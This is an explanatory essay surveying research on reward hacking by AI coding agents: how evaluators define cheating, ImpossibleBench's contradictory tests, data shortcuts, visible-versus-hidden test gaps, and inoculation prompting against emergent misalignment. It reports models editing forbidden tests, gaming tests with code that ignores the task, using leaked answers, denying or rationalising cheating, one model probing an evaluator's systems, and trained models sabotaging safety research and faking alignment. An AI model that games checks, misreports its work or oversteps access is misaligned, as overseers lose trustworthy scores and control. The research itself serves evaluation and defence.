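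Evaluators still have to decide what "improperly" covers. Each of Gui's tasks asks a model to fix a problem in an old version of an open-source project, which the project's developers have since fixed. Gui counts seeking information from after the old version as reward hacking, and grades its severity by how far the model goes beyond what an engineer could legitimately access. But if a model looks through the project's history with a routine command and comes across a later fix, Gui counts that as honest because the model wasn't directly looking for it. Gui also counts it as honest when a model reproduces a fix it remembers from training.

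This is a sensible way to judge a model's conduct, since a model has little control over what it remembers. It is less useful for judging the score. If the evaluator wants to know how well the model fixes problems nobody has solved yet, a remembered fix is as misleading as a stolen one, so Gui may be unable to use the result even after excusing the model.

An evaluator also has to apply the definition to more runs than people can read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving other language models a list of each benchmark's known cheating risks, with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewing models can choose "other" for cheating that the list doesn't cover and add a separate flag for an unintended solution. AISI also uses a language model to search for cheating, and its staff manually review transcripts before publishing any estimate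 of a model's capabilities.

The published rates measure different things. Hamin and Edelman count tasks that a model solved by cheating, while AISI counts all attempts, including those that failed. The Decoder reports that AISI detected attempts in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and that the rates for the five models tested ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Much of the difference between these rates and CAISI's 0.1% could come from the counting methods and the tasks, rather than from models having become far worse. AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it attempted to cheat.

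### Asking the model

Another possible criterion is whether the model recognises that the user would object. Floyd reports in a newsletter post that METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its tricks matched the user's intent, and that o3 answered no every time. If models always answered like that, evaluators could let them decide many of the hard cases.

When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models often admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide to whether they would cheat either. Many models cheated without having reasoned about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

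A model can also recognise a shortcut without thinking it wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) examined runs in which a model had exploited a flaw in its data. For six of the seven models, the transcripts showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of these runs. One of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro, presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs.

A definition of cheating based on the model's own opinion would clear a model that misread the task or had learned to deny everything. But the model's answers about its behavior can help a developer decide what to fix. If the model misread the instructions as allowing the shortcut, clearer instructions may be enough. If it predicted that the user would object and took the shortcut anyway, the problem is probably in its training.

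### Tests that no correct program can pass

One of AISI's evaluations was impossible to solve because someone had accidentally misconfigured it. The model tried so persistently to get round this that it attempted to reach AISI's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming problems from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description of what the program should do. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a test might require 3 when the description implies that the function should return 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. A program that follows the description can't pass, so Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as cheating.

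Of the problems, 103 came from LiveCodeBench, which mostly need a single short program, and 349 came from SWE-bench, which involve real projects with many files. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems, and 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench problems.

On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, Claude models that cheated mostly edited the tests, which the instructions expressly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, often leaving the tests alone and writing code that passed them but didn't do what the description asked. An evaluator who checked only for edited tests would have caught most of the Claude models' cheating but missed much of GPT-5's and o3's.

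On the simpler problems, instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which forbade editing the tests, on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not shape the code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest, while o3's was over 85% and 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect models' performance on the original problems.

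It's debatable whether all of the 92% is cheating. The loosest prompt gives two instructions that can't both be carried out, and a model that passes the tests has obeyed one of them. A programmer given the same instructions by a manager might reasonably guess that the tests mattered more. The strict prompt removes this excuse, so the rates under it are better evidence of a willingness to break rules. On the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 still passed 54% under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones.

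Another measure let models stop and ask for a human to intervene. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench problems from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Many of the OpenAI models' violations therefore seem to have happened because the models had no other way to finish. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original problems. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though other ways of cheating still worked.

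Even with a boundary this sharp, some cases are hard to judge. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it by saying that it kept the program compatible with older versions. A language model checking for cheating accepted this explanation, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had invented it or misunderstood the task. Overall, their monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench problems. The researchers knew that all of these runs were violations because they had built the tasks that way. With ordinary tasks, an evaluator relying on the same monitors would have missed a large share of the violations.

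### Shortcuts that a model could ignore

Impossible tasks show what a model does when honest work can't succeed. Prasad and colleagues instead gave models tasks with an optional shortcut in the data. Each model had to build a prediction program and could check the program's score on a public test set any number of times. Afterwards, the researchers scored the program on a second test set without the shortcut.

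In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a user or device, and the number to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The first term depends on the features $x$ that the model can learn from. The second, $b_e$, is a fixed offset for each source that does not depend on the features. For example, suppose the rows are readings from machines, the reading predicted from the features is 40, and one machine always reads 15 higher. A program that looks up that machine's earlier readings will predict 55 and be nearly right. But the second test set contains only new machines, which have no earlier readings to look up.

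Two language models judged each run, and 57.1% of the runs counted as reward hacking when their verdicts were combined. The rates for the seven models ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. In half the runs, the prompt included a rule that warned against this kind of shortcut and several others. The rule lowered the overall rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 percentage points more often with the rule than without it. Asking models to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

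Without the rule, deciding whether a run counts as hacking depends on assumptions about what the engineer wanted. A program that uses earlier readings from the same machines would suit an engineer who monitors those machines every day, but it would be useless to one who is about to install new machines. The models hadn't been told which engineer they were working for. With the rule, they had much less excuse, and 54.0% of runs still counted as hacking. That result is therefore Prasad and colleagues' strongest evidence, although it is lower than the figure without the rule.

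The judges' instructions also affected how much cheating they found. In another task, the answers were random coin flips, so no honest program could do better than chance on new data. The models had been told not to use the answers in the public test set except through the scoring program. The models often read the answers anyway and used them to choose between candidate programs. But the judges were instructed not to count reading the answers as reward hacking if the final program didn't incorporate the leaked answers and did no better than chance on the second set. They found hacking in only 16.3% of these runs. The rate would probably have been much higher under AISI's definition, which covers forbidden actions as well as misleading results.

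Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoid judging conduct altogether. They give a coding model a description of a program and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as a user would need. Their measure of reward hacking is

$$\text{gap} = \text{pass rate on visible tests} - \text{pass rate on hidden tests}.$$

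If a model passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 28 percentage points. Across 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, all the leading models scored at or near the maximum on the visible tests, but gaps between their visible and hidden scores remained. Smaller models had larger gaps.

A developer can use this number to judge how far to trust a set of tests, without having to work out what anyone intended. But it doesn't show whether a model wrote code just to satisfy the tests or tried to build the whole program and made mistakes. Smaller models presumably make more mistakes when they have to combine features, so their larger gaps don't necessarily mean they cheat more.

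The effect of a written rule varies from 91 percentage points for GPT-5 on one set of problems to about 6 on average in Prasad and colleagues' tasks. The wording may matter in ways nobody understands yet. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task taken from METR, and spelling out what it mustn't do didn't help. When the prompt warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten. With so few runs, this is only a hint that threatening a penalty can work where spelling out the prohibited actions doesn't.

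### Permitting the hacks

Developers can also change what counts as cheating by allowing it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what happens when a model learns to reward hack during training, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Its main steps, as later researchers describe them, were:

1. Take a language model and tell it about some possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on made-up documents that mention them.
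2. Train it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those hacks earn full reward.
3. Once it has learned to hack, test it in situations that have nothing to do with programming tests.

The models began to misbehave well beyond programming. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. These models still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour no longer followed. The technique is called *inoculation prompting*, and according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it was the most reliable remedy tried in the study.

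An obvious reading is that permission changes what a model learns about itself. If the developers forbid hacking but reward it anyway, training strengthens whatever makes the model willing to defy them. If they permit hacking, writing the same code follows their instructions, so training should not make the model more defiant in general. On this reading, models distinguish cheating from permitted behaviour even when the behaviour is identical.

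Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models regularly learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The most misaligned models trained with descriptions of the hacks in their prompts averaged only 4.0 to 6.4% misalignment. The prompt that asked a model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic found. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. When only a few per cent of responses are misaligned, permission to hack can't lower the rate by much.

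Jose and Stastny found that giving models permission to reward hack clearly reduced the misalignment that came with learning to do it. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 problems adapted from ImpossibleBench and combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Across five training runs without permission, models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With a prompt that called reward hacking acceptable in this case, models still hacked but scored about the same as those that had never learned to.

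The researchers then tried permitting reward hacking in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it when challenged and judging its own hacks more favourably. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every model that had received no permission.

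A model that says hacking is acceptable may still generalise from learning to hack as if hacking were wrong. Jose and Stastny suggest that the original model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents couldn't override this association and may have strengthened it. Similar documents could create a new association. When the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, the model gave more answers based on consequences after it learned to hack. The experiments used one model and one set of tasks, with four or five training runs for each condition, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might do more.

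In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) offer a less encouraging explanation of why permission in the prompt works. They suspect that models often learn to misbehave only in situations that resemble their training. To illustrate this, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. When they rewrote one of those questions to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers to it were misaligned.

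Something similar happened after inoculation prompting. The models behaved well on ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one that had given permission, even when the new prompt meant the opposite. If the models had learned only that the behaviour was fine when permitted, a prompt that withheld permission shouldn't have triggered it. They seem to have learned, at least partly, to associate a certain kind of prompt with bad behaviour.

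This doesn't rule out the first explanation, because Dubiński and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker but persisted when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, both of which they consider closer to what Anthropic did. They think inoculation prompting may still be worthwhile, as long as developers don't take good behaviour on standard tests as proof that it worked.

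A model that has been told to pass programming tests by any means is following its instructions when it hacks them, but its score still doesn't show whether its programs work. A developer who permits hacks during training therefore needs other tests, which the model can't pass by hacking, to find out whether it has learned to program.
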